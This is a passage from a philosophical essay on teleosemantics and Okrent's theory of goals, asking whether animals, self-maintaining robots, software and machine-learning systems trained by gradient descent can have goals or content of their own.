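Sober himself warned against assuming, like Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, that everything about the mind has a purpose. A tune stuck in someone's head is a mental state, but it may have no purpose. This is a problem for any view that defines all mental states by their functions. Okrent can reply that he is concerned with states that help explain action, but he will then need to say more about daydreams.

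### What the frog sees

Teleosemantics is the view that the content of a representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, it began in the mid-1980s with work by Millikan and David Papineau. It is part of a wider attempt to show how the inner states of a purely physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact.

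Functions are useful here because causes alone can't account for error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a representation stands for whatever causes it, hers stands for cats *or* crumpled paper, and she hasn't made a mistake. We can avoid this result by saying that the representation stands for what it is supposed to respond to, or for what must be present for it to do its job.

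The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things. These are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who studied the frog's optic nerve in 1959, observed that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. Whether the snap at the pellet is a mistake depends on what the signal in the frog's brain represents.

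Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were mostly flies, so ancestral frogs that snapped at one also snapped at the other. We can explain their survival equally well with any of the three descriptions of what they caught. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main objection to teleosemantics, because if the functions are indeterminate, so are the contents.

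Millikan answers by looking at the systems that use the signal, which she calls its consumers. In the frog's ancestors, the tongue and stomach did their job only when there was something nourishing to swallow, and whether it was dark made no difference to the stomach. The signal therefore means, roughly, that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the signal, which evolved to respond to certain visible features and can't detect nourishment. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The frog is therefore right about the pellet, and nothing in its eye or brain has malfunctioned. It could still misrepresent something if, for example, damage to its retina made it snap at a large, motionless snail. Neander's account fits the way physiologists explain a frog's vision, but it implies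 that a frog could keep swallowing lead pellets without misrepresenting them.

Papineau begins with desires. He holds that a desire is for the result it has the function of bringing about, and that a belief is true if the actions it leads to would satisfy the agent's desires. In "Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy" (1998), he argues that this account gives definite contents to beliefs and desires when they are separate states that can combine in different ways. The frog has only a single signal that serves as both report and command, and Papineau accepts that nothing settles whether it is about flies, food or dark specks.

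Okrent's success condition gives the same answer for the frog as Millikan's theory. Frogs stay alive by eating, so the frog snaps for the sake of food, and the snap would succeed if food were within reach. But Okrent would first have to ask whether the frog believes anything, since a frog that keeps snapping at pellets is more like the wasp at her burrow than like the lion.

In 1960 Jane Van Zandt Brower and colleagues reported that toads stung by bumblebees afterwards refused to eat them, and tended to refuse harmless flies that look like bumblebees. This is learning by punishment, but Okrent requires more than that for beliefs and desires. So he should probably say that frogs and toads snap for the sake of food without believing that it is there. On that view the frog has no beliefs, so he doesn't have to decide whether they are about flies or dark specks. But he does need some other account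 of what physiologists mean when they say that a nerve signal carries information about a passing fly.

Pointing out that "fly" is a human word doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander. Allen considers a similar objection to saying that a dog believes a squirrel ran up a tree. People who use the word "squirrel" may know that squirrels are close relatives of rats, but the dog doesn't. Allen replies that if we compare what dogs and people can tell apart, we can describe the dog's belief in English and explicitly cancel the implications that don't apply. We could do the same for the frog, but even a complete list of what frogs can tell apart wouldn't settle the dispute, because Millikan and Neander already agree that a frog can't distinguish a fly from a pellet by sight.

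### Where Okrent meets teleosemantics

Garson argues that Okrent is closer to Millikan and Papineau than readers of *Nature and Normativity* would guess. He points to Okrent's account of the call "rhino", on which the call is true if the hearers' response to it would succeed. Garson describes this as a fusion of teleosemantics with success semantics, the view that a belief is true under the condition in which actions based on it succeed. Success semantics goes back to Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey thought we could call this a belief that such caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that the chicken avoids them because of those experiences.

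Okrent's view closely resembles Millikan's. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. As with "rhino", we find out what the signal means by asking when the response to it would help.

Millikan thinks "good" depends on what diving did for earlier beavers, whereas Okrent thinks it depends on what beavers need to go on living. Ordinary beavers give us no reason to prefer either answer, and in cases like Swampman, each side reaches a conclusion that the other finds absurd. According to Garson, Okrent spends only a few paragraphs of *Nature and Normativity* on Millikan, although he discusses her at greater length in *Rational Animals*. A few paragraphs is too little, given how much of her theory he could accept.

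Fred Dretske took a different approach from Okrent, holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested the idea on marine bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them down towards mud without oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly.

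In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature can represent something distant, rather than just a nearby sign of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. If no fixed list of nearby signs covers all the ways it might learn, its state can't merely stand for a list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies. Another worry is that newborn animals seem able to misperceive things before they have learned anything. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

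This closely resembles Okrent's distinction between a bacterium, which merely acts for goals, and a lion, which has beliefs. It also suggests an argument that Okrent could use. A lion may come to recognise buffalo by their smell, their tracks or the birds that follow them. These signs have nothing in common except what they help her to catch. To explain why she treats them alike, we have to mention both the buffalo and the fact that she is hunting them.

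### Predicting a lion by treating her as rational

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can assume that it will work as it was built to, as we do with an alarm clock. When a thing is too complicated for either, we can adopt the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits.

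An obvious worry about the intentional stance is that it works for everything. Dennett notes that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it would behave exactly as predicted. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay where it was, so the stance gives us no predictions that we couldn't easily have made without it.

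According to the review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okrent regards his theory as a more elaborate version of the intentional stance. He thinks Dennett misses the step of assigning goals to types of agent. Suppose a lion and a zebra in the same grass both see a buffalo upwind. They may have the same belief about where it is and both be perfectly rational, but only the lion will creep towards it, and to predict this we need to know what lions eat.

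Dennett tells us to consider the agent's purpose and suggests that we begin by attributing desires for such things as survival and food, so it may be unfair to say that he misses the role of purposes. The better complaint is that rationality is only part of what we need to interpret an agent, and that we also need an explanation of where its purposes come from.

As Allen explains, Dennett argued in 1987 that even human intentionality is derived, because it depends on the body's role as a survival machine for its genes. On his view, we can't say what our mental states are about until we know what they are for in evolutionary terms. He gives the example of a vending machine that detects American quarters and is moved from New York to Panama, where people use it to detect a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin was a mistake in New York but is correct in Panama, only because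 the machine's users now want it to detect a different coin. Dennett thinks our own states get their meaning in a similar way, with natural selection taking the place of the users.

Okrent can't accept Dennett's view that organisms are vehicles for their genes, because he holds that a lion's most basic goal is intrinsic. She eats to stay alive, not to serve anything else. Okrent's description of her eating is the more natural one. Dennett's view works better for the salmon, which swims upstream, spawns and dies. It behaves much like a vehicle for its genes and is hard to describe as looking after itself.

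Dennett sometimes writes as if "Mother Nature" had purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when he did so in 1988, he also seemed to treat our own beliefs as useful devices for prediction. These views are in tension, because if nature's purposes are also predictive devices, we can't use them to explain why such devices work.

### Whether lions really have beliefs

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises much the same question about Okrent. He says that lions have beliefs, but in a passage the review quotes, he writes that the content of a state "arises out of the role of that state in the explanation" and justification of what the agent does. As far as we know, only humans explain behaviour by beliefs. So perhaps a lion has beliefs only because we are disposed to describe her that way, or perhaps there are no beliefs at all, only a human habit of explanation.

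Okrent replies to Brandom that a reason can be appropriate even if nobody ever gives it. This reply, which also helps here, relies on Brandom's own distinction between sense dependence and reference dependence. One idea is sense dependent on another if we can't understand it without understanding the other. It is reference dependent on another if nothing can fit it unless something fits the other. We may need the idea of explanation to understand what a belief is, but lions could still have had beliefs before anyone existed to explain them.

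This answers the worry that beliefs need observers, but it doesn't show that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. A navigator can properly explain why a star has set by treating the sky as a turning sphere, although no such sphere exists. That explanation would have been just as appropriate if nobody had given it. Okrent therefore needs to say what about the lion makes the explanation of its behavior true, and not just appropriate.

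Some functionalists identify a desire with whichever brain state plays the right causal role. The desire is then as real as the brain state and moves the animal's legs, but if a lion and an octopus use different kinds of state, they can't literally share a desire for food. Other functionalists identify the desire with the fact that the animal has *some* state that plays the role. A lion and an octopus can share this, but the particular brain state seems to cause all of the animal's movement, so it is less clear that the desire itself causes anything.

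Okrent could combine these answers. He says that some state of the lion must account for the difference between hunting and not hunting, and the review reports that he regards a state's content as its having "an abstract relational property". So we might say that a state of her brain moves her, and that its relation to her goal makes it a desire for buffalo. Dennett has compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are also abstract. A hoop has a centre of gravity whether or not anyone calculates it, even though there is only air at that point.

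The comparison suggests how real Okrent needs beliefs to be. If the lion had perceived the buffalo as downwind, she would have circled instead of crouching, and this would be true even if human beings had never existed. If Okrent is right about goals, her goal doesn't depend on us either. Together these facts seem enough to make it true that she believes the buffalo is upwind, and they distinguish her from the navigator's sphere. The reviewer could still ask why we should describe these facts in terms of belief and not just perception or skill. That is a fair question, but it is about which kind of mental state she has and gives no reason to think we invented it.

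Much of Okrent's view therefore depends on whether goals are independent of us, which functionalists and Dennett don't need to establish. The positions compare as follows, with some entries inferred from a view's definitions. "History" means the history of selection or learning that produced the agent's states.

| Position | What fixes content | Where error comes from | Does history matter? | Could a machine qualify? |
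|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | The state's causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states | A departure from what the system would do in ideal conditions, or from what is typical of its kind | No, unless it helps to decide which kind the system belongs to | Yes, if its states have the right causal relations |
| Teleofunctionalism | The causal role that the state is supposed to play | A state or mechanism fails to do its job | Yes, if past selection determines what that job is | Yes, if its states have the right functions |
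| Teleosemantics | The functions of the systems that produce or use the representation | For Millikan, the condition that its users need is absent; for Neander, the producing system responds to the wrong thing | Yes, on the usual account of functions | Yes, if selection, learning or design can give its parts the right functions |
| Intentional stance | The beliefs and desires that make best sense of what the system does | The system falls short of what a rational agent in its position would believe or do | Only as a guide to the system's purposes | Yes, if the stance predicts it well enough |
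| Okrent | The state's role in explaining acts that already have goals | The action would have served the goal if things had been as the agent took them to be | Not directly, though it may help to settle what type of agent it is | Not as his formula stands, because it requires an organic agent |

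## Whether a machine can have goals without being alive

Okrent's 2007 formula for goals applies only to "organic" agents, so it rules out every ordinary machine. His 1996 paper "Why the Mind Isn't a Program (But Some Digital Computers Might Have a Mind)" had argued that a computer might have a mind.

### What a mind is, and which things have one

Okrent's 1996 paper responds to Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on practical skill to get around in the world, and that nobody can write this skill down as a set of rules. Drawing on Heidegger, Dreyfus concluded that a computer that manipulates symbols by rules is very unlikely ever to think. Okrent largely agrees with Dreyfus about what Heidegger requires of a thinker but disagrees about what follows for computers.

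Heidegger uses *Dasein* for the kind of entity that can have intentional states, and *being-in-the-world* for its way of existing. As Okrent reads him, such an entity acts for goals and uses tools as tools, which means using them as people in its community are supposed to. Someone who only ever used a hammer as a paperweight would not understand what a hammer is, even if it held the paper down well. Heidegger's "world" is the whole network of such proper uses, including those of nails, boards and houses.

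The argument against defining the mind as a program runs roughly as follows:

1. Something has intentional states only if it acts for ends and mostly does what it should, because it should.
2. A program specifies what a system will do, given its input and its present state.
3. No description of what a system will do settles what it should do.
4. So having intentional states can't consist in running a certain program.

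For example, a complete list of a carpenter's arm movements leaves open whether she is building a shed well or a boat badly.

One might object to the second step. If a chip overheats and the computer prints 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, we say it has gone wrong, apparently because it has departed from its program. But the program is a standard only because somebody meant the computer to run it. Without that intention, the program is just a table of inputs and outputs that doesn't describe the overheated computer, while some other table describes it perfectly.

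The argument doesn't imply Dreyfus's view that no computer was likely to think. Okrent concludes that one thing might both follow a program and act for ends as it should, because the two descriptions are logically independent. Similarly, no chemical formula defines what a banknote is, though every banknote has a chemical composition. A perfect forgery has the same composition but isn't money, and Okrent likewise accepts that a machine could move exactly as a person does without having that person's intentions.

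Alan Turing admitted in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation, but he denied that human behaviour therefore has no laws. Dreyfus replied that such laws may exist even if no computer program could embody them. Okrent points out that a program might equally be able to embody them, and says we can find out only by trying to build the machine.

Okrent's reply to Dreyfus is good, but it shows only that Heidegger's conditions don't rule out a thinking computer, not that any computer could meet them. Similarly, the meaning of "bird" doesn't rule out a flying bird that weighs two tonnes, but no such bird could exist. Okrent finds the question of whether a computer could meet the conditions much less interesting than the question of what a mind is, though the first is presumably what most people are asking when they wonder whether computers think.

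In *Husserl, Heidegger and the Intentionality Question*, Barua (2003) sides with Okrent and argues that Heidegger leaves more room for machine intelligence than his teacher Edmund Husserl does. Husserl thought that a calculation done "blindly" still needs someone with insight to justify it. Skilful coping with tools doesn't seem to need such insight.

Other readers of Heidegger are less willing to attribute goals to machines. Crowell, in *Heidegger, Care, and Reason*, allows that a robot could exercise skills that we can more or less reduce to a recipe. But *trying* to make a birdhouse involves holding oneself to the standards of success that come with being a carpenter, and different standards would apply if one made the same movements as an artist or a demolition expert. Okrent's first step already requires an agent to do things because it should. Crowell adds that what it means to be a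 carpenter is at stake for the person who tries, and it is hard to see what could be at stake for a robot.

### The man in the room

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle restates his Chinese room argument, first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. A Chinese speaker outside takes these for sensible answers. The man does everything a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a program, which is purely formal, isn't enough to give a mind its content.

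Okrent reaches the same conclusion about programs as Searle, but for a different reason. He thinks the formal rules leave out acting for ends, whereas he takes Searle to think they leave out consciousness. As Okrent reads Searle, an entity without conscious states couldn't count as thinking however it behaved. Okrent finds no such requirement in Heidegger, so he can allow that a machine might count as thinking because of how it acts.

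The difference matters when we give the computer a body. Searle considered a robot with a camera and limbs, and imagined the man inside its head. Some of the symbols would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but the man wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before. Okrent could answer that we should ask whether the *robot* acts for ends, since a lion's nerve cells don't know anything about buffalo either. (This answer is an inference, as his 1996 paper doesn't discuss the robot.) It wouldn't persuade Searle, because he doesn't think the robot understands anything either.

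Searle later went further and denied that computation is a physical feature of anything. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He accepts that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thinks that a thing's states would still count as symbols only because someone treats them as symbols.

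If Searle is right about this, his point helps Okrent, because a description that depends entirely on how someone chooses to interpret a thing can hardly prevent that thing from acting for goals. On Searle's view, brains also fall under such descriptions, and they still think.

### From tools to organisms

The 1996 condition was wrong for animals by Okrent's later standards. The 1996 paper mentions that a tiger hunting its prey seems as good an example of goal-directed activity as any, although tigers don't use tools. In *On Layer Cakes*, first given in 2006, Okrent (2010) says that agents without language can do things for reasons "even if they can't use tools or be Dasein", so the tiger qualifies.

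The change seems to have the opposite effect for machines. The 1996 account required a computer to have the right style of action in the right social setting. *Rational Animals* would require it to be the right type of organic agent, and skill with a hammer, however great, would not make it one.

Okrent's later work also makes it harder to argue that a machine could get its goals from society. On the account of reward he used against Brandom, we can't reward a machine that has no wants or needs, so it can't learn our norms in the way he describes. It would have to have goals first. Okrent doesn't draw this conclusion about machines, but it seems to follow.

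None of this contradicts the logical point from 1996. "Runs a program" and "is an organism" are also independent descriptions, so Okrent could consistently say that a computer might have a mind if it were also an organism. His texts allow at least three readings of what counts as "organic".

On the strictest reading, only things that are literally alive have goals of their own. This reading best fits the wording of the formula. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent writes that "it is only living things that we say might have the capacity to perceive". Garson reports that *Nature and Normativity* describes life as a pattern of *chemical* reactions, which would exclude most machines.

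A looser reading requires self-maintenance but allows it in any material. In explaining what we call alive, Okrent's talk mentions only things whose behaviour keeps an unlikely, repeating pattern of events going. The fuller definition of an organism that Garson reports doesn't mention any particular material either. So a machine organised in this way might count as an organism, though Okrent doesn't say so in these passages.

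On the loosest reading, organisms are just the first known case of things with goals that nobody assigned, and other things might have such goals on some other basis. This reading is also an inference, and a weaker one. The 1996 paper supports it by discussing goals and norms without requiring life, but the later books count against it. According to the review of *Rational Animals*, Okrent understands all of an agent's behavioural goals in terms of the intrinsic goals of living things, and Garson reports that Okrent derives every other norm from the norms of life.

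The second reading fits his reasons best. He says that the lion hunts for the sake of eating because eating keeps both her and her hunting going. That explanation doesn't depend on what she is made of.

### The missile and the flare

A heat-seeking missile has an infrared sensor in its nose. When the hottest thing in view drifts left, the fins turn the missile left. If the pilot of the target aircraft drops a flare and the missile follows the flare, the people who fired the missile will say it missed, even though its steering worked as usual and brought it to something very hot.

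The aircraft was the missile's goal only because people built and fired it to hit aircraft, so that goal is derived. Suppose a film crew buys a missile that is otherwise the same but has no warhead, and fires it at flares. Following a flare now counts as success. By contrast, eating is part of a lion's intrinsic goal. If she stalks a stuffed buffalo, she will go hungry whatever anyone wanted her to do.

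The missile steers itself, and Rosenblueth and colleagues, who called target-seeking machines intrinsically purposeful, would raise this as an objection. But steering itself doesn't make the standard of success the missile's own.

The missile could have a goal of its own even though it destroys itself when it succeeds. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a Pacific salmon dies after spawning. Being designed by somebody doesn't rule out having an intrinsic goal either, though the idea that it does is more tempting.

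In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute replaced a bacterium's genome with one they had synthesised chemically, and the resulting cells grew and divided. They had copied most of the genome from nature, but suppose a later team designed a bacterium, molecule by molecule, to clean up spilled oil. It would still have to feed and could starve. Cleaning up oil would be its derived goal, but it would also have whatever intrinsic goal other bacteria have. Okrent's formula refers to the kind of agent something is, regardless of who made it.

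In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Daniel Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself put into hibernation inside a robot. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival machines for hundreds of years without his help, so he has to build it to make its own decisions. Dennett holds that the robot's goals derive from the sleeper's, and that ours derive from our genes in much the same way. If we don't think this origin makes our goals less real, we shouldn't think it makes the robot's goals less real.

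Okrent rejects the claim about genes, but he can agree that the robot might have goals of its own. If the sleeper dies after ten years and the robot carries on, guarding his capsule no longer serves any purpose of his. Finding fuel still keeps the robot going, and running out seems to be a failure for the robot whether or not anyone is left to mind. So, at least on the self-maintenance reading, refuelling could be the robot's own goal, even though the sleeper gave it the ability to refuel.

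### Why self-maintenance might matter

Enactive theorists explain minds by the way living things keep themselves going and deal with their surroundings accordingly. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential definition of agency along these lines in "Defining Agency" (2009). They require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality: it must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity.*
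- *Asymmetry: it must be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings, not merely something that the surroundings push about.*
- *Normativity: it must regulate this activity by norms of its own.*

In "Defining Agency" (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde conclude that an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

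We decide whether a robot vacuum cleaner's charging dock is part of the robot, and we decide that leaving crumbs on the carpet is a failure. By contrast, a bacterium's own reactions build the membrane that separates it from the water, and its need to keep those reactions going makes some ways of swimming better for it than others. The argument is that a standard belongs to a thing only if something about that thing sets it, and that self-maintenance does this without our help.

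Barandiaran and his co-authors take simple cells as their model, but they say that this kind of organisation isn't restricted to living organisms. Their view therefore supports the second reading of Okrent rather than the first.

Experiments by Di Paolo suggest why flexible behaviour might not be enough for a machine to have goals. In 2000 he reported simulated robots that approached a light, and whose artificial nerve cells changed their connections whenever their activity left a certain range. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the robots turned away from the light at first, but after a while they approached it again. Yet Di Paolo didn't conclude that the robots cared about the light. He argued in 2003 that their internal stability and their approach to light went together only because he had selected robots that had both, since stability didn't require them to seek light rather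 than darkness.

That seems right about the robots, but a similar point applies to animals. Natural selection connected the taste of sugar with swallowing, and an animal can enjoy a sweetener that doesn't nourish it. The difference must be that sugar usually helps keep the animal alive, whereas the light did nothing for the robots.

In 2024, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the 2009 conditions to current AI and argued that a large language model isn't an autonomous agent, because it doesn't produce itself through its own activity or generate its own norms. Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025) argues similarly that consciousness probably depends on being alive. His argument is about experience, however, and Okrent's wasps can have goals whether or not they experience anything.

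In "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2025), Leonard Dung assesses a system's agency by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, and how well it can plan and act for reasons. A system could score well on all of these without maintaining itself. These measures are useful for comparing systems, but an enactive theorist will ask what makes the goals the system's own.

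McShea and Babcock complain that long-established dichotomies have distorted debates about teleology. In earlier work they rejected the contrast between externally directed artefacts and self-directed organisms, arguing that larger structures guide both. A bacterium follows a sugar gradient in the water, much as a homing torpedo follows the sound spreading from a ship. This may well be how both find their way, but it doesn't explain why the bacterium itself benefits from reaching its target, while the torpedo's success benefits the navy.

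### A robot that feeds and repairs itself

Engineers have built parts of such a machine. The tortoise-like robots that Grey Walter made in Bristol in the late 1940s returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. EcoBot-II, also from Bristol, ran on electricity from microbes that digested dead flies, although people had to supply the flies. Philippe Wyder and colleagues reported in "Robot metabolism" (2025) that a robot made of magnetic bars could add a spare bar to its body and use it as a walking stick, but people had made the bars.

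Imagine a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. It finds its own fuel, detects when a joint is wearing out, and fits a new one from a heap of spare parts. Without these activities it would stop working within a month. If Okrent requires chemical life, the robot has no goals of its own. If he requires only self-maintenance, there is a fairly good case that it has at least one goal, finding fuel, because fuel keeps it running and it changes its route when the usual supply is empty.

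A defender of the stricter organisational account could object that the robot doesn't make its own joints; a factory does. But animals also rely on things they can't make. Humans must get vitamin C from food, and a person fitted with a pacemaker doesn't lose their goals. It would be more reasonable to treat self-production as a matter of degree, though a robot that can only swap ready-made parts produces far less of itself than a bacterium does.

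The robot refuels in order to keep going, but finding survivors does nothing for it. On Okrent's account, it would therefore refuel for its own sake and search the rubble only for ours. This is a more serious problem because the search may be by far the more intelligent activity. It might involve planning a route, listening for voices and correcting mistakes, while refuelling takes one simple routine.

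A second robot might search in exactly the same way but draw its power through a cable. If only the first has goals of its own, the reason must be that it refuels and repairs itself, since the two search identically. Yet someone who thinks that the first robot is really looking for survivors will find it hard to deny this of the second. This is the best argument against requiring self-maintenance, because it suggests that whether something is a search depends on the activity itself rather than on how the robot is maintained.

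Okrent can reply that neither robot is looking for survivors in the way a rescuer is. If both dug up mannequins all day, they would fail the people who sent them, but nothing would go wrong for the robots. This reply is consistent and explains why the missile and the cabled robot belong in the same category. The drawback is that a self-maintaining robot might have an intrinsic goal that hardly matters to anybody, while everything impressive it did had only a derived goal.

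### Software that people keep running

Suppose the rescuers refuel the robot themselves, but only if it finds survivors. Its searching then keeps it running, much as herding sheep gets a dog its dinner. Many programs are in a similar position. A company keeps a chess program running as long as customers pay to play against it, and switches it off when they stop.

When a company keeps a chess program because it plays well, the program's good play helps explain why it still exists. Larry Wright defined functions by this kind of relation between a thing's effects and its existence. But a popular song also survives because people like it, and nobody thinks the song is trying to please them. If programmers make all the program's improvements, then the program, like the song, does nothing different when people lose interest, and it is the company that maintains and adjusts it for the company's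 own purposes.

Dependence on its users isn't enough to exclude the program, though. Domesticated silk moths can't survive in the wild, and people have bred them for thousands of years and feed the caterpillars leaves. But a caterpillar that stops eating has failed by a standard that isn't only the silk farmer's, because it digests the leaves and builds its own body out of them. The chess program doesn't use electricity in any comparable way.

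A different program might come closer if it monitored how many people use it, rented its own servers with what they pay, moved its files when a server failed, and changed how it played when customers started to leave. Such a program would soon stop running if it stopped doing these things. Unlike a song or a flame, it regulates its own activity, so the self-maintenance reading gives us some reason to say that it plays well in order to keep running. The strict reading still excludes it because it has no metabolism.

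Enactive theorists often say that a living thing's existence must be precarious, meaning that its processes will run down unless it acts. The fact that a program can stop for a year and start again unharmed is a weak objection to calling it precarious, because a dried tardigrade can also stop nearly all its activity for years and revive in water, and biologists don't conclude that it never had anything to lose. A better objection is that it is unclear what the program maintains. It might be the running process, the file on the disk, or the business that pays for the server, and one can survive without the others. If the program replaced all its code with a better program because that was the only way to keep its customers, we wouldn't know whether it had saved itself or destroyed itself.

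Unclear identity isn't peculiar to software, since a similar question arises when a tadpole turns into a frog. But the tadpole's development connects it with one particular frog. We could describe the program in whichever way suited us, and the standard of success would change with our choice. Okrent can't accept a goal that depends on this choice, for the same reason that he can't let biologists decide whether lions have goals.

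James DiFrisco's objection that agency is a psychological concept raises another doubt. If he is right, self-maintenance doesn't make a bacterium an agent, so it won't make a robot or a program one either. We would then need to look for beliefs and desires directly, and Okrent's order of explanation would already fail for animals, even before it was applied to machines.

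## Whether training can give an AI system a goal

Engineers produce most of a modern AI system by training. They set up a network with random parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network does well at some task. The network doesn't keep itself going as a bacterium does, but its training history explains why its parameters are as they are. On the selected-effects account, hearts are supposed to pump because pumping explains why there are hearts. By the same reasoning, perhaps a network is supposed to do whatever explains why training left it as it is.

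According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain content by functions usually think that functions come from natural selection or some similar process, which leaves room for training to create them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that large language models did not evolve, and draws on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation (2018), which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements and allows learning from feedback to create functions too. This leaves open how similar training must be to natural selection to create a function, and whether a function acquired through training is also a goal.

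### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

Fred Dretske thought that a state could acquire a function during an animal's lifetime, through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates his conditions for when behaviour of type B is an action:

1. Internal states of type R are correlated with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
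3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the pellets taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learned this because the state correlated with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and that thought governs the bird's pecking.

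Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning has to establish the connection, since evolution or a designer could also do so. But without the learning requirement, a thermostat would count as acting on thoughts about the temperature. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument, and suggests that learning makes a system partly independent of what its designers knew.

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning, a claim that is hard to maintain now. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into a thousand categories. For each training image, the network assigned a probability to each category, and the training algorithm then adjusted the network's parameters to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern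 of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation.

AlexNet therefore seems to meet all three conditions, yet it isn't trying to do anything. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency. They may still be enough to give something a function. If a black-and-white football triggers the panda pattern, we can say that the pattern has failed to do what training set it up to do.

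### Synapses that compete

Justin Garson, the reviewer of *Nature and Normativity*, has a theory that also covers functions acquired within a lifetime. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that defenders of selected effects have no good reason to restrict functions to things that reproduce. On his view, *a function of a trait is an activity that caused it to reproduce, or to persist, better than others in a population.*

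Garson's main example is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if a kitten can't see with one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if the kitten can't see with either eye, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The synapses that carry signals from the working eye must be driving out the rest. Synapses don't reproduce, but these persist because they carry visual information, so Garson says that carrying it is their function.

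According to Hebb's rule, if one neuron often activates another, the connection between them grows stronger. Garson holds that this strengthening by itself creates no new functions, because no connection has been selected over another.

Garson needs some kind of competition to exclude rocks. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson first replied that the rocks aren't a population, since how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Critics then imagined rocks that do affect one another, by grinding together in a pile, crashing into one another down a mountainside, or turning in a tumbler. In his latest version, Garson requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Synapses meet this requirement because they compete for the same target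 cell, but the rocks in a tumbler share no such resource.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Engineers train most networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error. If *L* is the error, *w* a parameter and *η* the size of the step, the rule is

*new w* = *w* − *η* × (the slope of *L* at *w*).

Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76.

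The procedure had a single value of *w* and calculated which way to move it, rather than trying several values and keeping the best. Butlin writes that training preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. This description is loose, since a typical step changes nearly all the parameters a little.

The next table applies Garson's conditions to his own example and to two kinds of training he doesn't discuss. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour actions that lead to more of it.

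| Garson's condition | Synapses in the kitten | Parameters under gradient descent | Actions under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several items of the same type | Yes | Yes | Yes, the actions open to the system |
| Some persist at the expense of others | Yes | Not usually, since nearly all of them stay and change in size | Roughly, since some become very likely and others very unlikely |
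| They persist because of what they did | Yes, they carried signals | Partly, since each change depends on how the parameter affected the error | Yes, reward followed them |
| They draw on a common resource | Yes, the target cell | Doubtful | Arguably, since the system can take only one action at a time |

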